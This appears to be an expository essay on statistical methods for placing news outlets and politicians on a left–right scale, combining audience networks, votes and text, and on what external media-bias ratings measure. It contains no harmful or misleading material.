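The calculation treats the text score and the number of shared commenters as independent once the positions are known, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities. *A Cumulative Ordered Spike-and-Slab Prior for Adaptive Dimension Selection* (2025) makes the same assumption in a general model for networks whose members have observed attributes. The assumption fails if something other than slant, such as region, affects both measures. The calculation would then count two newspapers' shared region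 twice as evidence of similar politics.

### Fixing the unit, the origin and the direction

The audience equation contains only distances between outlets, so, like voting data, it does not determine the scale. Casarin and colleagues set the unit by fixing β at 1, so two outlets one unit apart are expected to have 37% as many shared commenters as they would at the same position.

Casarin and colleagues fix the origin by centring the positions in each round of estimation, so that the average outlet is at 0. They also fit each country separately, so Italian and German positions are not on a common scale. A model that shared information between countries would need further assumptions, and they list the lack of such a model as a limitation.

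The text equation does not determine which end of the line is the left, because γ1 and the positions can change sign together. Casarin and colleagues therefore use one newspaper per country as an anchor. They assume that l'Humanité is on the left in France, and that Bild, Libero and ABC are on the right in Germany, Italy and Spain. If the estimation puts an anchor on the wrong side, the program flips the whole line.

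### Regimes of low and high polarization

The model also lets outlets' positions change over time, but only by switching between a small number of regimes. All of a country's outlets are in the same regime on a given day, and each outlet has one position per regime. The outlets are close together in a low-polarization regime and further apart in a high-polarization one. A table gives the probability of moving from one day's regime to the next, which is the "Markov switching" in the paper's full title.

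This keeps the number of unknowns manageable. For 40 outlets over 729 days, two regimes require 80 positions and 729 daily labels, whereas a separate position for every outlet on every day would require 29,160. The disadvantage is that all outlets switch regimes together. If one newspaper moves right under a new editor while the others stay where they are, the model can represent the move well only if a regime change happens at the same time.

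In a version with five regimes, France, Germany and Spain tended to move from high towards lower polarization over the two years. Italy moved back and forth between regimes, and Spain did so to some extent. Casarin and colleagues conclude that there was no general shift towards high polarization on Facebook in this period.

"Polarization" has a narrow meaning here. The popularity terms are constant over time, so if every pair of outlets loses half its shared commenters in a quiet week, the model can fit the change only by increasing the distances between outlets. The periods of high polarization were those with fewer shared commenters. As a check, Casarin and colleagues added each day's total number of comments to the equation for Italy. The sequence of regimes was consistent with the earlier one, but local and national outlets now behaved differently, and the researchers had to use the distances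 among national outlets alone to decide which regime was more polarized.

### Estimation and a test on simulated data

No formula gives the probable values of all these unknowns directly. Casarin and colleagues use a sampler, a program that moves through possible values and spends more time at the more probable ones. It starts from a guess and then repeats seven steps, each of which updates one group of unknowns while holding the rest constant:

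1. the popularity of each outlet
2. the precision of the text scores
3. the coefficients γ0 and γ1 of the text equation
4. the position of each outlet in each regime
5. the spread of the positions in each regime
6. the probabilities of moving between regimes
7. the regime of each day

In each of the first four steps, the program proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that makes the data and the priors together more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable, to explore the whole range of plausible values. In the last three steps, it draws new values directly. The estimate is the average of the values it visits, and a 99% credible region contains 99% of them.

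The fourth step combines the two kinds of data. In the version without regimes, changing a French outlet's estimated position affects how well the model fits its 61 links to other outlets and its single text score. The priors have little influence. For example, Casarin and colleagues give γ1 a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, which hardly restricts it. Fitting the model on a laptop takes about 45 minutes without regimes and more than 20 hours with them.

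To test the method, Casarin and colleagues simulated a media system of 20 outlets over 100 periods, with known positions. In the high-polarization regime, ten outlets clustered around −0.75 and ten around 0.75. In the other regime, the clusters were at −0.25 and 0.25. The sampler recovered the positions, the popularity terms and the regimes well. When they refitted the model without the text equation, the credible regions became wider, so the text had made the estimates more precise. The sampler assigned more periods to the wrong regime in further tests where the two regimes were closer together.

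The simulation shows what text can add under favourable conditions. The simulated data came from the model's own equations, so every assumption held. The simulated text was far more informative than the real text turned out to be, with a loading of 0.5 and a precision of 200. An outlet at −0.75 had an average score of 0.38 and an outlet at 0.75 had an average of 0.57, each with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

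For the Facebook data, the one-dimensional model with two regimes gave loadings between about 0 and 0.3 and precisions of roughly 25 to 40. Even with a loading of 0.3 and a precision of 30, the same two outlets would average about 0.44 and 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.09. On many days the left-wing outlet would have the more right-wing score. Averaging over hundreds of days removes much of this noise but does not help if the loading is close to zero.

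### The Facebook data and the Pew survey

The original data cover the Facebook pages of 225 national and local outlets, which published 4.7 million posts and received 165 million comments. The networks contain 197 of these outlets: 62 in France, 47 in Germany, 45 in Italy and 43 in Spain. Some of the others had probably disappeared from CrowdTangle, the Facebook tool that supplied the text of the posts.

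For the simplest version of the model, which has one dimension and no regimes, Casarin and colleagues added up the daily numbers of shared commenters over the two years and averaged the daily text scores. A person adds one to the link between two outlets for each day they comment on both. Someone who did so on 100 days adds 100, while someone who commented on one outlet on Monday and the other on Tuesday adds nothing. The positions therefore depend heavily on very active commenters, whose politics may differ from those of ordinary readers.

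They compared the estimated positions with a Pew Research Center survey in which members of the public placed major outlets on a left–right scale from 0 to 6. The survey covers 25 of the outlets: eight in Italy, seven in France, five in Germany and five in Spain. The correlation was 0.73.

The correlation of 0.73 is imprecise because it comes from only 25 outlets. The usual way to get a rough interval is to apply the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which turns 0.73 into 0.929, with a standard error of 1/√22, or 0.213. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.87. Squaring those limits shows that the positions could account for between about 22% and 76% of the variation in the ratings. Even a correlation at the lower limit would be evidence that the line is related to left and right.

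The comparison covers only differences between outlets in the same country, because Casarin and colleagues subtracted each country's average from the Pew scores and the estimated positions are also centred by country. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the model would correctly place a French outlet to the left of a German one.

The anchors also make agreement slightly more likely, because Bild, Libero and ABC are among the 25 outlets and the analysts placed them on the right in advance. Fixing the direction cannot create a close match by itself. But with only five outlets each in Germany and Spain, fixing one on the correct side makes some agreement likely even if the other positions are poor.

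The 25 outlets rated in the comparison are all major national ones. The other 172 include the local and regional newspapers, whose shared audiences are the most likely to reflect where people live. The correlation is therefore good evidence about the positions of Le Figaro and Libération, but much weaker evidence about those of local papers such as the Gazzetta di Parma or the Diario de Ibiza.

As a check, Casarin and colleagues also ran a standard clustering algorithm on the same networks. It found more than two groups of outlets, which fitted into a left-wing half and a right-wing half according to both the model and the Pew ratings. The algorithm alone could not have shown this because it does not order the groups. Estimating positions on a line is therefore more useful for measuring slant, as long as the line represents political differences.

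### How much the text contributed

The loading γ1 shows whether the text indicator rises and falls with the estimated positions. In the version without regimes, which produced the correlation of 0.73, γ1 was clearly different from zero only in Italy. The relation was weak in France, and the text was mostly irrelevant in Germany and Spain. Ten of the 25 outlets in the Pew comparison are German or Spanish, and another seven are French, so for most of the comparison the agreement is largely evidence about the audience network. Casarin and colleagues similarly conclude that data on how users interact with outlets may be enough to classify them politically.

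The German text scores suggest what went wrong. In the ranking by text alone, the left-wing daily taz is next to the nationalist-right weekly Junge Freiheit. At the other end, the left-wing weekly der Freitag is close to Bild, which served as the right-wing anchor. This may be because vocabulary alone does not distinguish support for a party from attacks on it, though the ranking does not prove this.

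A loading near zero keeps a poor indicator from distorting the positions very much. *Covariate Selection for Joint Latent Space Modeling of Sparse Network Data* (2026) goes further, using a model in which many loadings are exactly zero to separate attributes related to the network from those that are not. Either approach can show that an indicator does not follow the line found in the network, but not whether the indicator or the line is closer to slant. If the main line in the German network had been regional, a good political text indicator would also have had a loading near zero.

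Casarin and colleagues also compared how well the model fits with and without the text. The table gives the change in the log predictive density, which measures how probable the observed numbers of shared commenters are under the model. Higher values mean a better fit. The total log predictive densities range from about −1.2 million in Germany to −2.3 million in Spain. The middle column compares one-dimensional, two-regime models with and without the text. The last column gives the change from adding a second dimension to the model with text.

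| Country | Change in fit from adding text | Change in fit from adding a second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | +108,700 |
| Germany | −100 | +69,100 |
| Italy | −500 | +160,500 |
| Spain | +12,400 | +177,100 |

In France and Germany, adding the text made practically no difference to the fit. In Italy, it made the fit slightly worse on this measure but slightly better on the deviance information criterion, which also accounts for how well the model fits the text scores. These results are compatible because the text somewhat influences the Italian positions, which makes the model fit the network slightly less accurately.

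The result for Spain is harder to explain. Without text, the positions can fit the network as closely as possible. Adding text can only pull them away from that best fit, so the fit should change little or get slightly worse, as in the other countries. A gain of 12,400 suggests that the sampler had not found the best solution in the run without text, perhaps because it had sorted the days into regimes differently. If so, the text helped the sampler find a better solution, but the gain is not evidence that Spanish outlets' wording reveals their slant.

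Casarin and colleagues also tried a model that keeps the popularity terms but replaces the estimated positions with the text scores themselves:

log λ_ij = α_i + α_j − β(L_i − L_j)²

In all four countries, the model that uses text scores as positions fits the network worse than any of the models that estimate positions. This is not surprising, because only estimated positions can be adjusted to fit the audience data.

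Even so, this simpler model reproduces one feature of the data almost as well as the full one. Some outlets share far more commenters than others, and in France the ratio of the variance to the mean of these totals was 814. The model with text scores gives 673 and the one-dimensional model with estimated positions gives 683, while a model with the same expected count for every pair gives about 1. The popularity terms in both of the better models probably account for most of this match, so a model can reproduce large differences in audience size without capturing much about politics.

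A language model has no page of commenters, so a joint model would need some other kind of behavioural data. If those data were sparse, the estimated positions would depend mainly on text indicators. That would be a problem if the text indicators were like those used in Germany and Spain, which had weak loadings and so had little relation to the estimated positions.

### A second dimension

With two dimensions, each outlet has a position on a map instead of on a line. Rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged, so the audience data do not determine which direction is political. Casarin and colleagues use the text to identify the political direction. They let the text score depend only on the first dimension and fix its loading on that dimension at 1.

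The second restriction, which fixes a loading at 1, is an assumption about the data. In many statistical models, fixing one loading at 1 only sets the unit of the scale, but here β = 1 has already done that. Under this assumption, moving one unit along the first dimension raises an expected text score of 0.50 to 0.73. With the loadings estimated in the one-dimensional model, which were between about 0 and 0.3, the same move would raise it to 0.57 at most.

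The precision of the text scores was also lower in the two-dimensional models with two and three regimes, at roughly 16 to 24. This would be expected if the fixed loading exaggerates how strongly the text responds to position. The two-dimensional version cannot show whether the text is informative, because fixing the loading assumes that it is.

The second dimension picked up similarities that have little to do with left and right, such as geographic proximity or shared ownership. As the table shows, in every country allowing for these similarities improved the fit far more than the text did. A one-dimensional model can only represent them on its single dimension, so they can affect the positions that the analyst reads as political.

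Separating them did not visibly improve the agreement with Pew. In the two-dimensional model with two regimes, the correlation was 0.66 for positions in the low-polarization regime and 0.62 for positions in the high-polarization regime. The one-dimensional model gave 0.69 and 0.68. With 25 outlets, differences of this size mean very little, and all four correlations use the same ratings, so they are not independent confirmations.

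A larger difference appeared when Casarin and colleagues added a third regime to the two-dimensional model. The fit improved in every country, but the correlations with Pew were 0.63, 0.67 and, in the regime of highest polarization, 0.30. Based on fit, they prefer a version with five regimes. Fit measures how well a model reproduces who comments where, and a model can improve it by capturing the effects of geography, ownership and busy news days. Choosing the version that best measures slant therefore requires evidence from outside the model.

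## How joint models decide what weight each source gets

A model that combines two kinds of data gives each of them some weight, even if nobody chooses a number. The model of Casarin and colleagues has no setting for this. On a log scale, it simply adds the evidence from the two sources:

log probability of all the data = audience part + w × text part

Here w is 1, though an analyst could just as well try 5 or 0.2. Leaving w at 1 does not give the two sources equal influence, because each source's influence depends on how far it narrows down the positions.

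The Italian data has 45 text scores, one per outlet, but 990 counts of shared commenters, one per pair of outlets. A single count can also be far more informative than a text score. Suppose an outlet is one unit away from another whose position is known, and the model predicts 20 shared commenters. That count alone estimates the distance between them with a standard error of about 0.11. A text score with a loading of 0.3 and a precision of 30, a fairly strong signal by the standards of the Facebook data, estimates the outlet's position with a standard error of about 1.2. Statistical information is one over the squared standard error, so the count provides more than 100 times as much.

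The way an analyst prepares the data also affects how much weight each source gets. Adding up shared commenters over 729 days makes the counts hundreds of times larger than on a typical day, and the model treats larger counts as stronger evidence. But averaging the text scores over the same days still leaves one score per outlet.

These weights are appropriate if all the model's assumptions hold, but its assumption that the links are independent does not. Very active readers add to many links at once, so the audience data get more weight than they should.

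The number of actors of each type matters too. *Scaling Data from Multiple Sources* (Enamorado, López-Moctezuma and Ratkovic, 2020) explains a finding from Jessee's *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* (2016). When citizens and politicians are placed on the same line, their estimated positions can change with the relative sizes of the two groups, because the groups weight each question differently. Suppose a question about gun laws has a loading of 2 among legislators and 0.5 among citizens. A model fitted to 100 legislators and 5,000 citizens will estimate a loading close to 0.5, so a legislator's answer will count for much less than in a model fitted to legislators alone. A few dozen language models added to a large voter survey would likewise be scored with the voters' loadings.

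### Weights chosen by the analyst

The simplest way to combine votes and speech is to put them in one table, with a column for each bill and each phrase, and scale the whole table. Senators use thousands of phrases but cast far fewer votes, so the result will be close to a scaling of the words alone.

*Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text* (Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic, 2018) extends the standard vote model so that the same underlying preferences produce both a senator's votes and the words in floor speeches. It uses sparse factor analysis. Factor analysis explains many observed variables by a few unobserved dimensions, and the sparse version also estimates how many dimensions the data support. The paper's version allows for outliers and for the many zeros in word counts, since most senators never say most phrases.

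Kim and colleagues found two stable dimensions in recent sessions of the US Senate, one ideological and one related to senators' leadership roles. They also recovered reliable positions for rank-and-file senators without using their own votes, relying only on the leaders' votes and the speech that leaders and other senators have in common. This is encouraging for placing an actor that produces plenty of text but has no voting record, provided its words relate to position in the same way as a senator's.

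Their model still needs a number that balances the two sources, and Enamorado and colleagues point out that it does not estimate this number from the data. An analyst can refit the model with several values and compare the results, but has to judge which one is suitable.

Shen, Bail and Volfovsky (2026), in *Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks*, combine Twitter follows with the words in tweets to address an instability in positions based on follows alone. They used correspondence analysis to compare scores from follower networks collected in 2015 and 2022. The scores of Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all moved about halfway to zero. Shen and colleagues doubt that these politicians' views had changed that much, and suggest that the politicians' followers had become more politically mixed.

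That explanation is plausible, but a change in the unit of the scale could produce the same pattern, since it would move all three by the same proportion. The reference accounts differed between the two years, and Shen and colleagues found in a check that the choice of accounts can change the location and scale of the results.

Their joint method has four steps:

1. For each pair of users, count the political accounts that both follow, and separately count the words that both have used at least once.
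2. Normalise each table of counts by dividing every entry by the square root of the product of the two users' row totals.
3. Add the normalised tables, multiplying the word table by a weight λ.
4. Take the second eigenvector of the result, which gives each user one score. The first eigenvector mostly reflects how active users are, and the second reflects the main division that remains.

The second step keeps the word table's larger numbers from outweighing the follows. Suppose two users share 6 followed accounts and 600 words. In a plain sum, words would make up 99% of the total. If the users' row totals are 40 and 90 for follows, and 4,000 and 9,000 for words, both normalised entries are 0.1.

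Shen and colleagues set λ to 1 and describe this as equal weight. It makes the two tables comparable in overall size, but not in their influence on the final scores. Take two equally large parties, and let a be the typical similarity of two users in the same party and b that of two users in different parties. The strength of the party division in a normalised table is then

(a − b) / (a + b)

If people in the same party share four times as many follows as people in different parties, the strength is 0.6. If they share 55 words for every 45 shared across party lines, it is 0.1. With λ = 1, the follows would have six times as much influence on the party division as the words. These numbers are invented, but follows are likely to have more influence than words unless the analyst removes common words, because people of all parties share a large everyday vocabulary.

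### Estimating what the sources share

Enamorado and colleagues avoid having to choose a weight by splitting the data into three parts. Each senator i has a position s_i that affects both votes and words, a position p_i that affects only votes, and a position q_i that affects only words. With one dimension of each kind, the model is

vote of senator i on bill j = s_i a_j + p_i b_j + noise

use of word k by senator i = s_i c_k + q_i d_k + noise

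The letters a, b, c and d stand for loadings. Before fitting the model, the method subtracts the row and column averages from each table, so a senator who talks a lot does not stand out for that reason alone. It also requires the shared positions to be uncorrelated with the source-specific ones.

Like Shen and colleagues, they use tables of similarity between actors, but they find the shared positions by multiplying the two tables instead of adding them. The next table uses three invented, uncorrelated patterns to show why this matters.

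| Pattern among senators | Strength in votes | Strength in words | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal to conservative | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Present only in votes | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Present only in words | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The sum is largest for the pattern that appears only in words. Giving words half the weight would put the votes-only pattern first, and no choice of weight would put the liberal–conservative pattern first in this example. The product is zero for any pattern missing from either source. Multiplying every entry in the word table by ten would multiply the last column by ten and leave the order unchanged.

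The shared position is a weighted average of the positions found in the votes and in the words. The method estimates the weights by maximising the likelihood of both tables. To judge whether a dimension is more than noise, Enamorado and colleagues compare it with dimensions found in randomly shuffled data. If the two sources have nothing in common, the method scales them separately.

Enamorado and colleagues applied a joint model to the US Senate of 2011–12. The dimension shared by words and votes ran from liberals to conservatives, much like the one from votes alone, and mostly economic words distinguished its ends. They also found a dimension specific to words, which ran from national security to budget concerns. The dimension specific to votes had senators from the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, at one end and senior committee leaders at the other.

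The budget dimension shows how a pooled analysis could go wrong. Senators who focus on defence speak differently from those who focus on the budget, whatever their politics, and with enough text that difference could become the main dimension the analysis estimates.

The Tea Party dimension is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to politics, because it may reflect a real conflict among Republicans that appears in their votes but hardly in their speeches. A researcher who keeps only the shared dimension would miss that conflict. A dimension can also appear in both sources without being political. For newspapers, the shared dimension could be regional.

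The method's results are also harder to interpret because it does not model how an actor chooses between yes and no. Enamorado and colleagues therefore call them scaled locations rather than ideal points.

### When two sources reflect two traits

Joint scaling on a single line assumes that both sources reflect the same trait and are independent once that trait is known.

If the sources reflect two different traits, the model still produces one score per person. Suppose follows depend on party loyalty, words depend on how combatively a person writes, the two traits have a correlation of 0.5, and both sources are free of noise. The table shows how the combined score changes with λ, the effective weight on words after allowing for how sharply each source divides people.

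| Weight on words (λ) | Correlation with party loyalty | Correlation with combativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The score measures almost only party loyalty at λ = 0.25, almost only combativeness at λ = 4, and a mixture of the two in between. Two studies that use different weights could therefore both label their line "left–right" while measuring largely different things. If the traits were completely uncorrelated, the score would follow only party loyalty for any λ below 1 and only combativeness for any λ above 1.

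Changing the weights can also change the order of individuals. Suppose one senator scores 0.5 by follows and 2 by words, and another scores 1 on both. In a simple weighted average with a fifth of the weight on words, the first senator scores 0.8 and appears less conservative than the second. With half the weight on words, the first scores 1.25 and appears more conservative.

Shen and colleagues note that choosing λ is hard, but that methods of this kind often give similar results over a wide range of values. This holds when the sources agree, so refitting the model with several values of λ is a useful test. Large changes in the positions are a warning that the sources may reflect different traits.

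Analysts can also scale each source separately and compare the results. Vafa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between senators' tweet-based and vote-based positions. Party differences alone could produce a correlation this high, so it does not by itself show that both sources measure a single trait. Suppose the two parties are equally large and average −1 and +1 on both measures, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each party. The overall correlation would be 0.94 even if the measures were unrelated within each party.

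Correlations within each party are therefore more informative. Political scientists have compared measures of congressional candidates' positions based on different kinds of data, such as campaign donations and Twitter followers. All the measures correlated strongly with party, but only modestly with one another within each party.

A senator's estimated position can differ between votes and text. Bernie Sanders was the 17th most liberal senator by his votes but the most liberal by his speeches. Vafa and colleagues consider the second result more sensible, because a yes-or-no vote cannot record the nuances of his opinions. The Republican Deb Fischer was the 11th most extreme senator by her votes but only the 43rd by her tweets, partly because she often tweeted about equal pay for women. Text seems to give the better estimate for Sanders, but it is less clear whether Fischer's tweets show a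 moderate streak or only an interest in a subject that Democrats also like to discuss. A joint model with a fixed weight would treat both cases the same way.

The independence assumption can fail even when there is only one political trait. A journalist and a member of Congress with the same politics will probably differ both in who follows them and in what they write. Suppose each source gives an estimate of position with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a standard error of 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.89, but a model that assumes independence will still give 0.71.

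### Whether clearer party separation means greater accuracy

Shen and colleagues tested their method on 933 "political elites", including politicians, journalists, think tank scholars and commentators. Positions estimated from follows alone were rather compressed, and the parties overlapped a lot. A text-only method separated Democrats from Republicans better, and the joint method separated them best, with independents near the centre. Hillary Clinton, Tucker Carlson and CNN looked moderate for their side when judged by follows alone, but stood out clearly under the joint method.

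They also applied the method to ordinary users from a 2017 experiment on exposure to opposing political views. Of the 1,176 participants, 335 had closed or restricted their accounts by 2022, and another 137 followed too few political accounts. Of the remaining 704, 62% were Democrats. The people who dropped out had been less active on Twitter. Positions estimated from follows alone conflicted with the stated party of 18% of the Democrats and 11% of the Republicans. Most of these mismatched participants had described their party ties as moderate or weak. The joint positions also mostly matched people's stated parties.

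Clearer separation between the parties is evidence that the text contains information about party, but weaker evidence that the positions have become more accurate. If Democrats average −1 and Republicans +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each party, the gap between them is 4 standard deviations. Adding 2 to every Republican's score and subtracting 2 from every Democrat's raises the gap to 12 standard deviations without moving anyone relative to others in the same party. A measure that recorded only party membership would separate the parties perfectly but could not distinguish a moderate from an extremist in the same party.

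The main benefit Shen and colleagues report is better identification of extremists, so the order within each party matters a great deal. They found that the most extreme 10% of accounts used "FBI", "FOX", "podcast", "Hunter" and "documents" more often than the most moderate half, which more often used "veterans", "bipartisan", "colleagues", "legislation" and "infrastructure".

These lists partly resemble the difference between commentators and members of Congress. Senators have colleagues and work on legislation even if their views are strong, and commentators may have podcasts even if their views are mild. Some of the words also reflect the news of late 2022, when the researchers collected up to 2,000 recent tweets from each account. For a busy news organisation, that many tweets may cover only a few weeks, so CNN could have moved partly because of the stories it was covering.

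Another result from Shen and colleagues raises doubts about the one-trait assumption for extreme accounts, where it matters most. For each elite account, they compared the accounts that were similar in wording with those that were similar in followers. The two sets matched less well for extreme accounts than for moderate ones. They take this as a sign that extremists have a distinctive rhetoric that networks do not capture. It could also mean that the text measures something other than left–right position, such as tone or occupation.

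Their simulation cannot show which of these explanations is correct. It gave 100 simulated users positions on one line and generated up to ten sources of data from those positions. Adding sources improved the estimates, especially at the extremes, as expected when every source reflects the same trait. A simulation in which some sources reflected a second trait would be a harder test.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Between 2017 and 2022, the average joint score of Republican participants fell from 1.362 to 1.123, while the Democrats' average barely changed. Shen and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have become more moderate or more varied in their online behaviour. The joint score does not show whether these users followed different people, wrote about different subjects or used different words for the same subjects. Separate scores for follows and words, each on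 a scale held fixed across the years, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Comparing the joint positions of members of Congress with their voting records within each party would be a stronger test of accuracy. This test can't be used for journalists and news outlets because they have no voting records. Shen and colleagues used existing media bias scores to classify the news accounts as liberal or conservative. These labels can show whether the model puts an outlet on the expected side, but not whether its distance from the centre is right.

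## What external bias ratings measure and what agreement with them shows

An external bias rating is a judgement of slant made outside the scaling model. Researchers use these ratings to check whether the model's estimated scale runs from political left to right, but the ratings differ a good deal in what they measure.

Three American organisations publish well-known ratings of news outlets. AllSides combines panels of reviewers with surveys of the public. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, politically balanced groups of analysts score individual articles, and the company averages these scores for each outlet. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes a weighted score for an outlet's politics and reporting. Pew Research Center (2018) asked people in Western Europe to place outlets on a left–right scale. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to do the same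 for European parties. *DomainDemo* (Yang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) scores websites by the politics of the Twitter users who shared them.

| Rating | Who judges | What they judge | Scale, left to right | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides | Reviewers and members of the public | Outlets and writers | −6 to +6 | United States |
| Ad Fontes Media | At least three analysts: one left, one centre, one right | Articles and episodes | −42 to +42 | United States; other countries by their own politics |
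| Media Bias/Fact Check | Contributors, with a primary editor deciding | Outlets | −10 to +10 | Mainly by US standards |
| Pew Research Center | People who have heard of the outlet | Eight outlets per country | 0 to 6 | Eight in Western Europe |
| Chapel Hill | Political scientists | Parties | 0 to 10 | Europe |
| Yang and colleagues | Nobody; a formula uses sharing data | Websites | −1 to +1 | United States |

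### How the raters reach their scores

AllSides aims to capture the average judgement of all Americans. In its blind surveys, people rate headlines and articles without knowing which outlet published them. AllSides averages the answers within each political group, then across the groups. The grouping matters because people's own politics affect their ratings. In a 2025 AllSides survey, 465 people gave the conservative outlet Blaze Media an average rating of 3.80, in the Right category, but respondents who described themselves as Right placed it in Lean Right. A sample with too many of these respondents would move the outlet's average rating towards the centre.

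In an AllSides editorial review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's recent work, discuss it and each give it a numerical bias rating. Some ratings come from a single reviewer. AllSides publishes its level of confidence in each rating, so researchers can exclude those with the lowest confidence.

Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues describe the Ad Fontes procedure in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, updated in July 2026. Three analysts usually score an article separately and then compare scores on a video call. If the scores are within eight points of each other, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may change their scores. If they still disagree, a second panel rates it. The analysts consider the political positions an article supports, its language, and what it leaves out.

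Ad Fontes bases an outlet's score on a selection of its prominent articles and gives more weight to strongly biased or unreliable ones, using a formula it does not publish. Suppose eight of an outlet's ten articles score 0 and two opinion pieces score −20. The plain average is −4, but if each opinion piece counted three times as much as each other article, the score would be −8.6. Otero and colleagues attribute the leftward score of the New York Times and the rightward score of the Wall Street Journal largely to their opinion sections. A text indicator based only on news pages could therefore disagree with Ad Fontes and still measure the slant of the news correctly.

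Media Bias/Fact Check scores an outlet on its economic views (35%), its social views (35%), the balance of its news reporting (15%) and bias in its opinion pieces (15%). A reviewer must read at least ten headlines and five full stories. News reporting by itself has little effect on the total. An outlet whose reporting scored −10, the furthest left possible, and that scored 0 on everything else would total −1.5, within the −1.9 to +1.9 range that the site labels "Least Biased". Few real outlets are likely to have that profile.

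DomainDemo replaces human judges with a formula. Yang and colleagues matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts with US voter records and collected the links those users shared between 2011 and 2022. The score of a website is

(r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the share of Republicans in the data who shared the site and d is the share of Democrats. If 2% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats shared it, the score is 0.33. Using shares prevents the larger party from pulling every site towards its side.

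The method covers more than 129,000 websites, far more than any panel could read. But party registration was unavailable for 20 states, where 42.7% of the users live, so Yang and colleagues mainly use a data company's estimate of how likely each person is to vote Democratic. The formula also counts a link posted to mock an article the same as one posted to recommend it. Yang and colleagues state that the score does not evaluate a site's content.

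### How closely the ratings agree

Otero and colleagues report a standard deviation of about three points between analysts, on a scale that spans 84 points. This is close agreement, but the analysts receive the same training and discuss large differences in their scores, so the scores are not fully independent.

AllSides's own methods sometimes produce very different results. Respondents in a December 2024 blind survey placed the technology magazine WIRED at −0.31, in the Center category. Two editorial reviews in early 2025 placed it in Left, and AllSides settled on −4.07. A simple average of the survey and a panel score could not have gone below −3.16, because the panel's scale ends at −6, so the editorial reviews must have counted for more. One likely reason for the gap is that the editorial analysis concentrated on WIRED's political coverage, while most of the magazine is about technology.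 Both methods may have been accurate about the articles they used.

Ratings can also change sharply over time. AllSides (2026) moved The Bulwark, a site founded by conservatives opposed to Donald Trump, from Lean Right to Left after a review in December 2025. Lean Right begins at +1.00 and the new score was −3.57, so the site moved more than a third of the scale. Six reviewers used a new method to rate 15 headlines and seven articles. The examples they cited as left-leaning were mostly criticism of Trump and his policies. The site's content may have changed, but reviewers may also have come to associate "left" with opposition to Trump. A slant measure that has not changed could agree with the old rating and disagree with the new one.

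Pew's survey compared the average left-right position of an outlet's users with where people who had heard of the outlet placed it. On a scale from 0 (left) to 6 (right), users of the French television channel TF1 averaged 3.3, but people who had heard of the channel placed it at 4.1. Users of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet also averaged 3.3, but people who had heard of the newspaper placed it at 2.4. The two outlets therefore look equally moderate when judged by their audiences, even though the public in each country sees TF1 on the right and Aftonbladet on the left. Pew Research Center's *In Western Europe, Public Attitudes Toward News Media* reports that audiences are generally near the centre and that outlets are perceived as more partisan.

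Different methods often agree well on the overall order of outlets. Yang and colleagues report substantial agreement between their audience scores and existing classifications. D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022), in *Machine-learning media bias*, used phrase frequencies in roughly a million articles to place about a hundred newspapers, and their results agreed well with human classifications. Gentzkow and Shapiro's index matched the Mondo Times ratings much less closely. As with senators of two parties, a high correlation may mostly reflect the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

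D'Alonzo and Tegmark also found a second dimension, which they interpret as bias for or against the establishment. A left–right rating does not measure this bias, so two outlets with the same rating can differ considerably in how they treat governments and large institutions.

### When a rating and a model share errors

DomainDemo is a convenient benchmark because it covers so many websites, but it is a poor independent test of a model based on audiences. For instance, being well known can move an outlet's score towards the centre in both DomainDemo and the model.

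Suppose true slant has a variance of 1 across outlets. The model's estimate and the benchmark each equal this slant plus a shared audience error with a variance of 1 and a separate error with a variance of 0.25. The estimate and the benchmark then correlate at 2/2.25, or 0.89, but each correlates with true slant at only 0.67. If their errors were equally large but entirely independent, they would correlate with each other at 0.44, so the increase from 0.44 to 0.89 comes only from the shared error.

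Public ratings avoid only part of this problem. People who rate an outlet by name may be thinking partly of its readers, which could contribute to the 0.73 correlation that Casarin and colleagues found between their audience-based positions and the Pew ratings. A blind survey is a better check in this respect because respondents do not see the outlet's name.

A text measure like that of Casarin and colleagues relies on experts' placements of parties, so it can share inputs with expert ratings. If the experts place a party too far to the right, outlets that use its vocabulary will also score too far to the right. If the same experts rated the outlets for the benchmark, their ratings could repeat that error.

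AllSides' editorial rules also allow a panel to consider blind survey results, complaints of bias and academic data when it changes a rating. A researcher who tests a published measure against AllSides should therefore check whether that measure helped produce the rating. They can do this on the outlet's AllSides page, which lists third-party analyses.

### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation shows whether two measures put outlets in a similar order with similar relative spacing, but not whether their zero points coincide. The table shows five invented outlets with an external rating and two possible sets of estimated positions.

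| Outlet | External rating | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

Both measures have a correlation of exactly 1 with the rating. Measure A puts the third outlet at 0, while measure B puts every outlet below 0. Someone who read negative scores as "left of centre" would conclude from measure B that all five were on the left.

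An analyst can convert measure B to the rating's scale with the formula

rating = 8 + 4 × position

A language model at −2.2 on measure B would then get a rating of −0.8, which would count as Center on the AllSides scale if the external ratings came from AllSides. The conversion assumes that the relation found among outlets also holds for language models, and it adopts the external rating's definition of the centre.

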